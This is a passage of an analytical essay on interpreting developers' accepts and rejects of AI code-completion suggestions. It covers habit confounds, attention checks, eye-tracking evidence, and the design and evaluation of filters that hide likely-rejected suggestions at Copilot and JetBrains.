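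Acceptance varies a good deal with what the programmer is doing when a suggestion appears. Programmers accepted 58% of suggestions when they had been waiting for one and 17% when they had been editing their own code. Attention may not explain the whole difference, because someone who is waiting has often just described what they want, which may make the suggestion better.

The study also suggests how often people accept code before checking it properly. Programmers labelled 61 segments as deferring thought, or about one for every six accepts. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. They may have glanced at the deferred suggestions, so this isn't a direct measure of $b$, the chance of accepting an unread suggestion, but it casts doubt on assuming that $b = 0$ for code.

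### Predicting accepts without looking at the code

Individual acceptance rates among the 21 programmers ranged from 14% to 61%. They worked on different tasks, so habit can't account for the whole range, and the group is too small to separate the effect of habit from the effect of task.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed a much larger sample of 66,239 log entries from 113 developers on 12 projects, collected over six months at a large technology company. They began with more than 50 features of the developer, the project and the immediate situation, measuring habits over a seven-day window. They kept those that clearly differed between accepted and rejected suggestions and dropped near-duplicates, leaving 12. They then trained a small neural network on the first 80% of the log and tested it on the last 20%.

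The network's predictions were right 97.3% of the time. The published scores imply that developers accepted only about 10% of suggestions in the test period, so always predicting a rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. A second test with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections is more informative, because guessing would score only 50%. The network scored 92.2% on that test.

A developer's recent acceptance rate was the second strongest signal. Without it, accuracy on the full test set fell by 6.5 percentage points, to about what one would get by always predicting a rejection. Removing the editor version, the strongest signal, lowered accuracy by 7.4 points.

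None of the 12 features describes the suggestion being predicted. Its length and its similarity to the surrounding code didn't differ enough between accepts and rejections to be included. The network therefore identified 86% of the accepts without any information about the suggested code. Taken at face value, this means an accept in this log reveals a lot about the developer and their software, but very little about the suggestion.

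In the Copilot telemetry, by contrast, removing all information about the suggestion lowered the AUC of Mozannar and colleagues' model from 0.795 to 0.631. A model using only the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it reached an AUC of 0.71. Identifying the programmer and training on other sessions by the same people raised the AUC only from 0.780 to 0.795. However, the model's inputs already included each programmer's previous five actions, which gave it some information about habit even without the programmer's identity.

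The importance of the editor version makes me cautious about the newer result. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a proxy for the AI model's version, and argue that suggestions had become less suited to newer code. That may be true, but an editor version is also associated with particular dates and teams, and perhaps with a particular way of logging accepts. If one team kept an old version and accepted nearly everything, the network could predict that team's accepts almost perfectly even if the version affected no one's decisions. Testing the network on developers absent from the training data would show how much of its accuracy carries over to new people.

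The paper also contains an example of how differences between developers can look like differences between suggestions. It reports that accepted suggestions took longer to generate, and concludes that developers value quality over speed. But this finding is based on each developer's average waiting time, and the waiting time for the individual suggestion made no significant difference. The data therefore show that developers with slower suggestions accept more of them, perhaps because they work on different projects, but not that a given developer prefers suggestions that took longer.

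### Five frequent accepters and two models

Differences between developers can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a company randomly assigns 25 developers to each of two completion models, and every developer sees 400 suggestions. Five of the 50 developers accept about 60% of the suggestions they see, while the others accept about 20%. Every developer is slightly more likely to accept a suggestion from model B than from model A. If four of the five frequent accepters are assigned to model A by chance, model A can still have the higher overall acceptance rate.

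| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other developers | 21 | 24 |
| Their acceptance rate | 20% | 22% |
| Frequent accepters | 4 | 1 |
| Their acceptance rate | 60% | 62% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 26.4% | 23.6% |

Model A wins by 2.8 points, although every developer would have accepted more from B. A split at least this favourable to A happens about one time in six. If the frequent accepters also use the tool twice as much as everyone else, a three-to-two split in A's favour is enough to put it ahead, so the worse model wins half the time.

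The large log makes A's lead look more certain than it is. Each model has 10,000 suggestions, and a standard test that treats them as independent would put the lead at more than four standard errors. But the experiment randomised 50 people, and the assignment of five of them decided the result.

The company could avoid this by giving every developer both models in random order and comparing each developer's acceptance rates for the two. If it has to assign each developer to only one model, it can adjust for habit using their acceptance rates from before the experiment. Copilot Arena's paired display also avoids the problem, because the same person compares two models in each vote.

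### Planted mistakes

A programmer with a high acceptance rate could be pressing Tab out of habit, or reading carefully and getting good suggestions. Hutchison and colleagues built a completion tool, Clover, for their study of 55 students. To try to tell these cases apart, Clover occasionally suggests a wrong line. For example, a student who needs `count++` to increase a counter might see `count--`, which decreases it. A student who accepts the line fails this "attention check". The researchers didn't warn the students about the wrong lines.

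Students with higher Tab acceptance rates failed a much larger share of the checks (a rank correlation of 0.73). The researchers take this as a sign that these students reflected less on the suggestions.

Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a student who accepts everything must fail every check. In the notation used earlier, with $a_w$ for the chance of accepting a wrong line after reading it, the two rates are approximately

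$$\text{ordinary lines accepted} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

$$\text{checks failed} = r\,a_w + (1-r)\,b$$

Both rates contain $(1-r)\,b$, the accepts without reading. If none of the students read anything and they differed only in how often they pressed Tab, the two rates would be equal for each student. With enough checks, the correlation would then approach 1, even though all the students were equally inattentive. The overlap is even larger in practice, because a failed check also counts towards the student's Tab acceptance rate. Ten of the 55 students had no Tab accepts by the study's definition, so they could fail a check only by typing the wrong line by hand.

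The difference between a student's acceptance rates for ordinary and wrong lines would be a better measure of reading. A student who accepts 60% of ordinary lines and 10% of wrong ones is evidently telling them apart. One who accepts 10% of both may not be reading at all, but fails no more checks than the first student. Readers can't distinguish these students using the published correlation, though the researchers could calculate the difference in rates from their log.

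The definition of an accept also matters. The study counted a Tab press as a rejection if the student immediately edited the line. That makes sense for the checks, since a student who inserts `count--` and corrects it straight away has noticed the mistake. But it means the "Tab acceptance rate" leaves out just over half of all Tab presses. Students who insert code to inspect it can therefore have a low rate, even though they would look like frequent accepters in an ordinary acceptance log.

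Failed checks correlated only weakly with how well students did on the task (−0.17). With 55 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.1, so the true relationship could be moderate. Performance was also close to all-or-nothing. Twenty-two students passed all 26 tests, and the average of 10.4 tests per student implies that the other 33 passed practically none. Students ran their programs 15.5 times on average, so a student who accepted a wrong line could still find the mistake that way.

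An accepted `count--` is a false endorsement in the preference data even if the student recovered and the finished program works, and a model trained on that accept would learn from it. The task score is therefore weak evidence of whether accepts are reliable labels.

It's hard to say how professionals would do on the same checks. These students were in the second course of an introductory sequence, where the instructor normally prohibits generative AI. Professionals should spot a reversed counter more easily, but they may also be more willing to press Tab and fix the line afterwards. Planting mistakes in their real work would be risky, so a toolmaker might do better to count how often each developer accepts suggestions that happened to be broken, such as ones that stop the program from compiling.

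### Where developers look

Eye tracking can measure reading without planted mistakes, but ghost text is hard to track. *PosEyeDOM* (2026), which describes a logging tool for such studies, explains that suggestions appear and disappear quickly, move when the developer scrolls and may never become part of the file. To know whether a developer looked at a suggestion, researchers need its exact screen position at each moment as well as the developer's gaze position.

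Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026), in *An Eye for AI*, recorded the gaze of 35 professional and student developers during programming sessions. The developers never looked at about half of the suggestions. They used fewer than 25% of those they looked at, and they spent about 0.9 seconds on average reviewing a suggestion.

This is the most direct estimate so far of $r$, the chance that a developer reads a suggestion, and it puts $r$ at no more than about a half. If developers accepted only suggestions they had looked at, then out of 100 suggestions they would accept at most 12 or 13, reject at least 37 after looking, and never see the other 50. At least half of the rejections in the log would then have nothing to do with the code, and the acceptance rate among suggestions that developers looked at would be twice the rate in the log.

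Developers who look at a suggestion may not read all of it. At the ordinary reading speed of 24 characters a second, they could read about 22 characters in the average 0.9 seconds, less than most lines of code. That may be enough time to see that a suggestion is going in the wrong direction, but it isn't enough to confirm that a longer one is correct. The average includes suggestions that developers didn't use, so they may have spent longer on those they accepted.

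Time on screen can also be a misleading measure of how long people spend reviewing a suggestion. In Clover, the average suggestion stayed on screen for 12.2 seconds before the student acted. The people and tools differ, but if students spent anything like 0.9 seconds reviewing a suggestion, most of that time went on something else. Longer times in Clover went with slightly fewer failed checks (−0.26) but also slightly worse performance (−0.17), perhaps because some students were stuck.

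Programmers may not see some suggestions because they are tiny. Mozannar and colleagues looked at the suggestions that their model rated most likely to be rejected and found a group of single characters, such as a bracket or a colon, which they suspected were too small to notice.

An earlier eye-tracking study compared whole sessions instead of individual suggestions. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had students write a Minesweeper game with Copilot and with a human partner, and got usable gaze data from 15 of them. They looked at each word or symbol of code for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 when typing alongside a partner and 664 when watching the partner type. This suggests that they scrutinized code somewhat less with Copilot, but the figures cover the whole session, so they don't show whether students read less before accepting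 a suggestion.

How carefully people read also depends on what they believe about the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, mostly students, programs in which Copilot had already written faulty sections, and told half of them where the code came from. That group found and repaired the faults more successfully, searched more and reported a higher mental workload. The participants were checking code that had already been generated, not deciding whether to press Tab, but the result suggests that $r$ could change with a product's warnings or reputation while the model stays the same. If so, a toolmaker can't measure $r$ once in a laboratory and use it to correct its logs indefinitely.

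The missing quantity is $b$. Alakmeh and colleagues published their data and scripts in a *Replication Package* (2026), and a companion website has playback videos of the sessions. Since they logged both gaze and use, someone could count how often developers accepted a suggestion without looking at it, and check whether a few people made most of those accepts.

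## Hiding suggestions that developers would probably reject

Developers reject most suggestions and never look at many of them, so a tool might be more useful if it showed fewer. In their 2023 paper on Copilot's telemetry, Mozannar and colleagues propose a method called conditional suggestion display from human feedback. It uses past accepts and rejects to estimate how likely the developer is to accept a suggestion, and hides the suggestion if the chance is too low.

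### The break-even point

How low is too low depends on the developer's time. Let $W$ be the time a developer needs to write the next piece of code alone. If Copilot offers a suggestion, the developer waits for it ($L$) and checks it ($V$). With probability $p$ they accept it and spend time $E$ editing the result. Otherwise they write the code themselves, which again takes $W$. The expected total is

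$$L + V + pE + (1-p)W$$

Without a suggestion the total is simply $W$, so showing one saves

$$p\,(W-E) - V - L$$

As long as editing is quicker than writing from scratch, this is positive when

$$p > \frac{V+L}{W-E}$$

Suppose a developer would take 20 seconds to write a piece of code. Waiting for a suggestion takes 1 second, checking it takes 3, and editing it after an accept takes 5. An accept then saves 15 seconds of writing, but waiting and checking take 4 seconds whether or not the developer accepts. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if the chance of an accept is above 4/15, or about 27%. At 10%, the developer would lose 2.5 seconds on average.

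The acceptance rate needed to break even varies a lot between suggestions. If the code takes only 3 seconds to write and needs no editing, and waiting and checking take a second each, the developer has to accept two in three such suggestions to break even. A filter with a single cutoff will therefore show some short suggestions that save no time. The same paper includes an experiment on how rewarding acceptance favours short suggestions.

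The formula also assumes that a rejected suggestion has no effect on how long the developer then takes to write the code. But some rejected suggestions remind developers of something useful, and others break their concentration. In the 20-second example, the break-even point would fall from 27% to 21% if the average rejected suggestion saved a second of writing, and rise to 31% if it added a second.

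### A filter in two stages

Acceptance is easier to predict once the suggestion exists, but generating a suggestion takes time and computing power. The filter therefore has two stages. Before Copilot requests a suggestion, a first model uses the code and the developer's recent actions to estimate the chance that the developer will accept it. If the chance is very low, Copilot makes no request. If the first estimate is inconclusive, Copilot generates the suggestion, and a second model estimates the chance again using the suggestion as well.

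In the paper's example, a programmer has begun a class for logistic regression and written a comment to request its prediction method. The first model estimates a 50% chance that the programmer will accept the suggestion, but the second estimates 10%, so Copilot hides it.

By the second stage, the wait for the suggestion is already over. In the 20-second example, this lowers the break-even point from 27% to 3/15, or 20%, so a suggestion with a 23% chance isn't worth requesting but is worth showing once it has been generated. De Moor and colleagues (2024) object that such a filter still requires generating suggestions that nobody sees, and adds further delay. Using only the first stage would avoid these problems, but its predictions would be much worse without any information about the suggestion.

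Telemetry doesn't record checking, editing and writing times separately, and it also lacks the programmer's hidden state, so the filter can't calculate a break-even point for each suggestion. Instead, Mozannar and colleagues limit how often it may be wrong when it hides something:

$$P(\text{developer would have accepted} \mid \text{hidden}) \le \beta$$

Within that limit $\beta$, the filter hides as many suggestions as it can.

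They evaluated it on the existing telemetry, in which 535 programmers saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted 33,523 (19.9%). At a strict setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. At a looser setting, it would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. De Moor and colleagues describe an earlier filter by Sun and colleagues that used only the code before the cursor and could hide 5% of suggestions with 94.5% accuracy, though on different data.

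### How many accepts the filter loses

Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the looser setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%. The 45.6% figure is too high because their formula confuses two shares.

The filter hides 52.9 of every 100 suggestions, and programmers would have accepted 8.7% of those, or 4.6 suggestions. Before filtering, they accepted 22.5 of the 100, so 17.9 accepts remain. The published figure instead treats the loss as 4.6% of the accepts, which leaves 21.5. Dividing by the 47.1 suggestions still on display gives 45.6% with the published formula, but the correct calculation is

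$$\frac{22.5 - 52.9 \times 0.087}{47.1} \approx 38\%$$

This 38% is recalculated from the published numbers and does not appear in the paper, but Mozannar and colleagues expected their own figure to be an overestimate.

| Per 100 suggestions | No filter | Strict setting | Looser setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shown | 100 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
| Accepted | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Shown but not accepted | 77.5 | 53.5 | 29.2 |
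| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |
| Share of accepts lost | 0% | 6% | 20% |

The last row is more important than the corrected rate. The filter hides one in five of the suggestions that programmers would have accepted, even though programmers would have rejected 91.3% of what it hides. Programmers reject most suggestions anyway, so if suggestions were hidden at random, 77.5% of the hidden ones would be suggestions they would have rejected.

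The same gap appears in the model that Jiang and colleagues built to predict from developers' habits whether they will accept a suggestion. If a company used it as a filter, developers would have rejected 98.6% of the suggestions it hid, but it would also hide 13.6% of the suggestions they would have accepted. A limit on $P(\text{accept} \mid \text{hidden})$ doesn't control the share of acceptable suggestions that are hidden, so a toolmaker should check both.

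Losing a fifth of the accepts could still be worthwhile. With the invented times, and ignoring the wait, hiding a suggestion spares the developer 3 seconds of checking but loses an average of 1.3 seconds of savings from accepts (8.7% of 15 seconds). The looser setting would then save about 90 seconds per 100 suggestions. But the developers in Alakmeh and colleagues' eye-tracking study spent only about 0.9 seconds reviewing the average suggestion. With that figure, the looser setting would lose about 21 seconds per 100 suggestions, and the strict one would roughly break even. So the case for hiding half of all suggestions depends largely on what it saves besides reading time, such as the time it takes to recover from an interruption.

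These calculations also assume that hiding one suggestion changes nothing afterwards. But a developer who doesn't get a suggestion types a little more and may get a similar one at the next pause, so some of the accepts counted as lost may only be delayed. De Moor and colleagues point out that Mozannar and colleagues did not try the filter on users.

### Filters in use

GitHub (2023) announced a simpler filter in Copilot's VS Code extension, a small model that runs on the developer's computer and uses basic information, such as whether the developer accepted the last suggestion. GitHub reported that the filter reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5%. It also reported better acceptance rates from a second version, shipped in January 2023, but gave no number. If "unwanted" means rejected, and the filter hid no suggestions that developers would have accepted, a 4.5% reduction would raise an acceptance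 rate of 22.5% to only 23.3%.

The announcement doesn't explain how the model works, but the programmer thakkarparth007 reverse-engineered the extension and, in *copilot internals*, describes a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language, the time since the last accept or reject, and the last character before the cursor. If the score is below 15%, the extension doesn't request a suggestion. An opening parenthesis before the cursor has a weight of 0.932 and a closing one has a weight of −0.999, so with everything else equal, the predicted odds of an accept are about seven times higher after an opening parenthesis. This is sensible, because a closing parenthesis often means that the developer has finished the expression.

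A 15% cutoff is right if waiting for a suggestion and checking it together take 15% of the time that accepting it saves, assuming that the score is an accurate probability of acceptance. The extension also discards suggestions that repeat themselves and ones the user has already typed.

GitHub does not appear to have announced that it uses Mozannar and colleagues' two-stage version. VS Code's list of the steps that produce an inline suggestion, published in November 2025, mentions no acceptance filter, though a summary could easily leave one out. By 2026, part of the decision about whether to show a suggestion had moved into the model that writes the code. The model in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* can respond to a request by suggesting no edit, and did so for 47% of the editing contexts in one offline test.

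The effect of a filter on real users is hard to measure without an experiment. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) describe a filter they added to a VS Code plugin at their research centre. The filter uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent accepts, but not the code itself, to determine whether to request a suggestion. Nine developers used the plugin regularly.

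| | Before the filter | With the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Requests blocked | 0 | 768 |
| Accepts | 427 | 486 |
| Accepts per suggestion generated | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepts per request | 18.4% | 22.2% |

The near-doubling of the acceptance rate can't come only from removing bad suggestions. At the old rate, 2,190 requests would have produced about 403 accepts. Even if the filter had blocked none of those 403, the acceptance rate would have been 28.4%. The other 83 accepts must have another cause. Most of the developers had not used an AI plugin in their editor before, so they may have got better at using it. Their tasks may also have changed. Or the filter may have made them more receptive by interrupting them less, which would be a benefit of the filter. Randomly leaving the filter off for some developers or on some days would have helped separate these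 explanations.

### Suggestions without a label

A model can learn from suggestions that developers reject, but when a filter hides a suggestion, the developer never accepts or rejects it, so nobody knows whether the filter was right.

Suppose a company uses the looser setting on 100,000 suggestions. The new log contains only the 47,100 that developers saw, of which they accepted about 17,900. It has no evidence about the 52,900 hidden suggestions, including some 4,600 that developers would have accepted. If the company trains its next filter on this log and counts the hidden suggestions as rejects, the new filter will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. If the company leaves them out, the new filter will have no examples of suggestions that the old one might have been wrong to hide.

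This problem gets worse when conditions change. For example, a better completion model might raise the share of hidden suggestions that developers would accept from 8.7% to 25%, which in the earlier example is enough to make them worth showing. The filter would keep hiding them because developers would have no chance to accept one.

The missing labels can also distort predictions about code that does appear in the log. Suppose the system generates suggestions at 100 moments when the code is very similar. The second stage reads the suggestions and hides 60, of which the developer would have accepted 5. It shows the other 40, and the developer accepts 20. A new first-stage model, trained only on the suggestions that developers saw, will predict a 50% acceptance rate for this kind of code. Developers would have accepted only 25 of all 100 suggestions, so the model will overestimate the value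 of making a request. If the company removes the second stage because of that estimate, the acceptance rate will fall from 50% to 25%.

Filters that use the developer's recent history can also prolong their own blocking. In Al Awad and colleagues' filter, the strongest predictor was the developer's recent acceptance ratio. After a run of rejections, the filter becomes more likely to block the next request, and a blocked request gives the developer no chance to raise the ratio. Other inputs keep changing, so the filter may start allowing requests again, but a few bad suggestions early in a session could suppress later ones for longer than the developer would like.

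Judging an existing filter from its own log is also difficult. Jiang and colleagues tested Circuit Breaker, a filter that the company they studied already had. It predicted an accept for 38% of the suggestions that developers rejected and only 15% of those they accepted, which is worse than guessing. Selection may explain this. If developers saw low-scoring suggestions only when they explicitly asked for them, those suggestions would have an unusually high acceptance rate in the log, and even a useful filter would look bad.

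That is unlikely to be the whole explanation here. The published scores imply that Circuit Breaker rated about 64% of the logged suggestions as likely rejects, yet developers saw them. So it wasn't hiding all likely rejects, unless most of the log came from explicit requests. It may simply have been a poor or outdated filter. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the logged suggestions had already passed through Circuit Breaker.

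### Showing a few of them anyway

Companies that block suspicious card payments have the same problem, because they never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) compares blocked payments to people who don't answer a survey. Survey researchers can give extra weight to respondents who resemble the people who didn't answer. This is impossible for code suggestions hidden by a strict filter, because the weight is one divided by the chance of appearing in the log, and that chance is zero.

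The remedy is to give suggestions that would otherwise be hidden a small chance of being shown, instead of none. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a conference talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends adding some randomness to the live system, both to evaluate the current model and to get unbiased training data for the next one.

The code completion tool could show a random 5% of the suggestions its filter would otherwise hide. Out of 52,900 such suggestions, it would show 2,645, and developers would accept about 230. Counting each of these accepts 20 times, the company would correctly estimate that the filter prevents 4,600 accepts. Adding them to the 17,900 ordinary accepts gives 22,500 per 100,000 suggestions, or 22.5%, which is the acceptance rate without a filter. Without this weighting, the acceptance rate in the combined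 log would be 36%.

Developers see about 2,400 extra suggestions that they don't accept, or 5% of the unwanted suggestions that the filter would otherwise have hidden. With the invented times, showing the random 5% takes about 75 minutes of developers' time per 100,000 suggestions, compared with the 25 hours that the filter saves. The company can then estimate the acceptance rate of its hidden suggestions to within about 1 percentage point.

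The estimate is much less precise for small groups. A programming language that accounts for 1% of the hidden suggestions would have only about 26 random displays, and its acceptance rate would be uncertain by about 11 points. A company can use its random displays more efficiently by showing a larger share of the borderline cases. Suppose 10,000 of the hidden suggestions are close to the cutoff and have an 18% acceptance rate, while the other 42,900 have a rate of 6.5%. Showing 10% of the borderline cases and 1% of the rest takes 1,429 displays, compared with 2,645 for showing 5% of everything. It also reduces the uncertainty in the borderline rate from 3.4 points to 2.4. The rate for the rest becomes less certain, but a small error there is unlikely to change whether the tool should show those suggestions.

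The tool has to record each suggestion's chance of being shown, because an accept now counts 10 times in one group and 100 times in the other. What the tool randomises also affects which suggestions it collects data on. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Causality in machine learning* (2017) distinguishes between randomising the inputs to a decision and randomising the decision itself. Adding a little noise to the filter's inputs would mostly affect borderline cases and give almost no data on clear-cut ones. Overriding the decision would give data on both, but the tool would sometimes show plainly bad suggestions. The same article mentions a test in which a system randomly withheld stories it would normally have recommended. A similar test for code would show what developers do without a suggestion they would normally get, including how long they take, but it would provide no labels for the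 hidden suggestions.

Inattention and habit affect the labels from random displays as much as they affect other labels. Developers may also behave differently once the filter is on. Because most of the remaining suggestions are good, they might read more carefully or stop checking. Random displays measure how developers respond under the current filter, so a company should keep running them instead of collecting the data once.

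Toolmakers can learn about hidden suggestions without interrupting anyone, but the evidence is weaker. According to thakkarparth007, Copilot's extension captured the surrounding code 30 seconds after each accept or reject. A toolmaker could do the same after hiding a suggestion and check whether the developer wrote something similar. That would show whether the model had predicted the code correctly, but not whether the developer would have stopped to accept it. For requests blocked at the first stage, the tool would also have to generate a suggestion in the background, using the computing power that blocking saves.

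Explicit requests are another source of evidence. If a developer asks for a suggestion when the filter has hidden one, the filter was probably wrong. De Moor and colleagues' rule of counting requested completions as wanted would capture these cases. But the absence of a request is weak evidence that the filter was right, since few developers will ask for a suggestion they don't know exists.

Microsoft's offline tests use a language model as a judge instead. In the benchmark described in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, an earlier model offered no edit in a third of the recorded contexts, so the judge must rate whether a new suggestion would be welcome there without a developer's reaction for comparison. Because language model judges' verdicts often differed from developers' votes in Copilot Arena, showing developers a few hundred suggestions at random would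 be a useful check on the judge's decisions.

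## JetBrains: deciding when to ask for a completion and which to show

Mozannar and colleagues tested their two-stage filter only on old logs. JetBrains has tried a similar pair of models on its users. One model decides whether to request a completion, and the other decides whether to show it. The work builds on an academic study that its first author, Aral de Moor, published two years earlier.

### Two reasons for a rejection

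A developer may reject a completion because the model couldn't write a good one, or because they didn't want one at that moment. De Moor and colleagues drew this distinction in their 2024 study of Code4Me, an open-source completion plugin with about 100 monthly users. They expected the first reason to depend mainly on the code around the cursor and the second mainly on what the developer was doing, with considerable overlap.

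JetBrains counted every requested completion as wanted to make the labels depend less on the model's ability. It counted a completion as unwanted only if it was automatic and the developer rejected it. The published figures imply that developers accepted about half of the completions they requested and only 2.6% of the automatic ones.

They trained several models on nearly 12,000 examples and tested them on about 22,000 others.

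| What the model could see | Requested completions let through | Accepted automatic completions let through | Rejected automatic completions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry | 99.6% | 99.1% | 1.4% |
| Telemetry and simple text features | 98.5% | 66.1% | 65.0% |
| Code around the cursor | 98.5% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| Code and telemetry | 98.6% | 78.0% | 71.4% |

The model with only telemetry let almost everything through, and giving a model telemetry as well as the code made no clear difference (the 78.0% is uncertain by about 6 points). But this telemetry included little more than things like the time since the last completion and the cursor's position in the file. Al Awad and colleagues' filter used richer telemetry and, in an offline test, blocked 41.6% of rejected suggestions and 3.5% of accepted ones, though the 3.5% was only about 3 out of 85.

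The high scores for requested completions probably come from a selection effect. Code4Me offered automatic completions only after certain characters, such as a full stop or an opening parenthesis, but developers could request one anywhere. Every example from elsewhere in the code was therefore a request, and requests were labelled as wanted. A model could score well just by recognising places where the plugin never offered completions automatically. It would learn nothing about whether developers want unrequested completions there, because the data contained no such cases.

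The live test removed this restriction, so the plugin could offer completions anywhere. Over two weeks, it handled about 74,000 requests from 34 developers, using one of four filters or no filter in each coding session. The acceptance rate was 1.42% without a filter, 1.44% with the best filter and 0.62% with the worst, which used telemetry and simple text features.

The best filter blocked 34% of requests. If the acceptance rates are shares of displayed completions, as the study's definition suggests, blocking requests at random would have done about as well. If they are shares of all requests, the filter blocked that third without losing any accepted completions. De Moor and colleagues published no error margins for these rates, and a few people who accepted completions often could easily affect them, since the study had only 34 participants.

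### A trigger and a filter

At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues (2026) used two models, one to decide whether to request a completion and one to decide whether to show it. The first, called the trigger, uses about 120 features of the situation, such as the developer's typing speed. If it allows the request, a language model writes a completion. The second model, called the filter, then uses a few hundred more features of the code context, the language model's run and the completion itself.

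Both are boosting models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025), a blog post, describes an earlier filter that checks, among other things, whether the names in a suggestion exist in the project, whether the suggestion repeats nearby lines and how confident the language model was. That filter takes up 2.5 MB on the user's computer and decides in one or two milliseconds.

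This division resembles the two reasons for a rejection, since the trigger's input covers only the situation and the filter's also includes the completion. But the labels don't separate those reasons, because both models treat an accept as positive and everything else as negative. In the Kotlin data, the filter has 2.5 negative examples for each accept and the trigger has 11.5, so the trigger's negatives must include many completions that never appeared on screen. Counting them makes sense for saving computing power, but they contain no information about whether the developer would have liked the code. If the language model writes poor code in some situation, the trigger will also learn to stop requesting completions there, even if developers want help.

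JetBrains has to switch off its old models while it collects data, so that it doesn't train on logs those models have already filtered. This makes completion noticeably worse for users, so the filter has a much smaller training set than the trigger. *All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Kalina and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company kept a separate group of users for collecting training logs for an older system that ranked pop-up suggestions.

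Users can also turn off the filters. JetBrains' current help page, *Code completion*, lists three settings, from "Focused", the default with strict filters, to "Creative", with none. Logs from "Creative" users could show how people react to completions that the filters normally hide, but these users chose to see more suggestions and may accept more of them than others would.

### When a developer keeps typing

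The help page lists pressing Escape, moving the cursor, and continuing to type as ways to reject a completion. De Moor and colleagues leave continued typing out of their cancel rate because it is a weaker sign of frustration.

Logs from the older pop-up lists, which offered single tokens such as a function name, show how misleading it would be to treat typing as rejection. Among users with the standard ranking, Bibaev and colleagues found that 24.7% of sessions ended with the user selecting a token from the list. In another 41.6%, the user typed out a token that was in the list. Counting these typed sessions as rejections would misjudge the tool in 63% of the cases where it had offered the right token. The share is probably lower for longer completions, which take more effort to type.

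The other signals are imperfect too. A developer who clicks elsewhere in the file may have remembered something unrelated. Tab also indents code, so a developer can accept a completion by accident if it appears just before they press the key. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a short delay that JetBrains added to prevent this.

The 2025 blog post reports that the earlier filter's training gave extra weight to explicit accepts and cancels, and gave an accept less weight the more the developer edited the code afterwards. This reduces the influence of ambiguous cases without anyone having to decide what each one meant.

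JetBrains mainly measures the share of code written by completion, which doesn't require interpreting rejections. Semenkin and colleagues count characters from both ghost text and pop-up lists, so they can compare users who have ghost text with users who don't. In their experiment, ghost text raised the share for Python from 17% to 22%. By 2025, *Mellum* reported shares of 39% for Python, 45% for Kotlin and 49% for Java with JetBrains' cloud model.

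Acceptance and cancel rates are shares of the completions shown, so a filter can improve both just by showing fewer.

### Offline and live results

De Moor and colleagues first tested the trigger and filter on logs in four languages. The smallest set had 61,000 completions from 4,200 Kotlin users, and the largest had 178,000 from 12,500 PHP users. They set the models to hide 10% of the completions that developers had accepted. Unlike Mozannar and colleagues' method, this directly limits the share of accepted completions lost. They then varied how much of the hiding the trigger did and how much the filter did.

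For Kotlin, leaving more of the decisions to the filter worked better. For PHP, the trigger sometimes did better despite having less information, perhaps because the filter had less training data.

JetBrains also tested a larger model that reads the code itself, on 28,000 completions from 98 users. At some settings it hid more completions than the boosting models while losing less accepted text, but it improved acceptance and cancel rates less. JetBrains has not tried it on users because of concerns about speed and leaking private code.

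The live experiments compared users with and without each boosting model. The table gives relative changes, and an asterisk marks changes the paper reports as not statistically significant.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
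| Cancel rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code completed | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

Acceptance rate and the share of completed code moved in opposite directions in all four comparisons. A team that looked only at acceptance rate would have seen a large improvement and missed a possible loss of about a tenth of the code written through completion.

The data neither establish nor rule out that loss. The Java result was not significant, so its 95% confidence interval must cover at least the range from zero to about −19%. The 2025 blog post says that the earlier filter raised acceptance by about 50% while keeping the share of completed code "steady". If "steady" means that JetBrains found no significant change, the two reports may be consistent. The earlier filter may also have been less strict.

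With the filter, Java developers saw 38% fewer completions and explicitly cancelled 61% fewer. The amount of completed code fell by roughly 10%, assuming accepted completions stayed the same length and the share of completed code moved in line with accepts. Many developers might like that trade-off.

Some of the improvement at JetBrains came from fixed rules that ran alongside the filter, such as hiding code that doesn't compile. Semenkin and colleagues had found that removing incorrect code lost only 1% of valuable suggestions.

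The trigger's effects were much smaller, probably because both groups in that experiment had the filter, which would have hidden many of the same completions. The paper is unclear about whether these effects are significant. Its table marks none of them as uncertain, but its text says that the trigger "did not significantly reduce the number of generations".

The reported significance also looks doubtful given the number of users. If a 2.4% fall in completed code is significant with 3,511 users, the margin of error is less than 2.4 points. With the 157 Kotlin users in the filter experiment, the margin should be about five times as wide, or at most 12 points, which would make the 13.9% fall significant too. Either the trigger results are missing some asterisks, or the experiments differed in some other way, such as how long they ran.

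### When one completion changes the next

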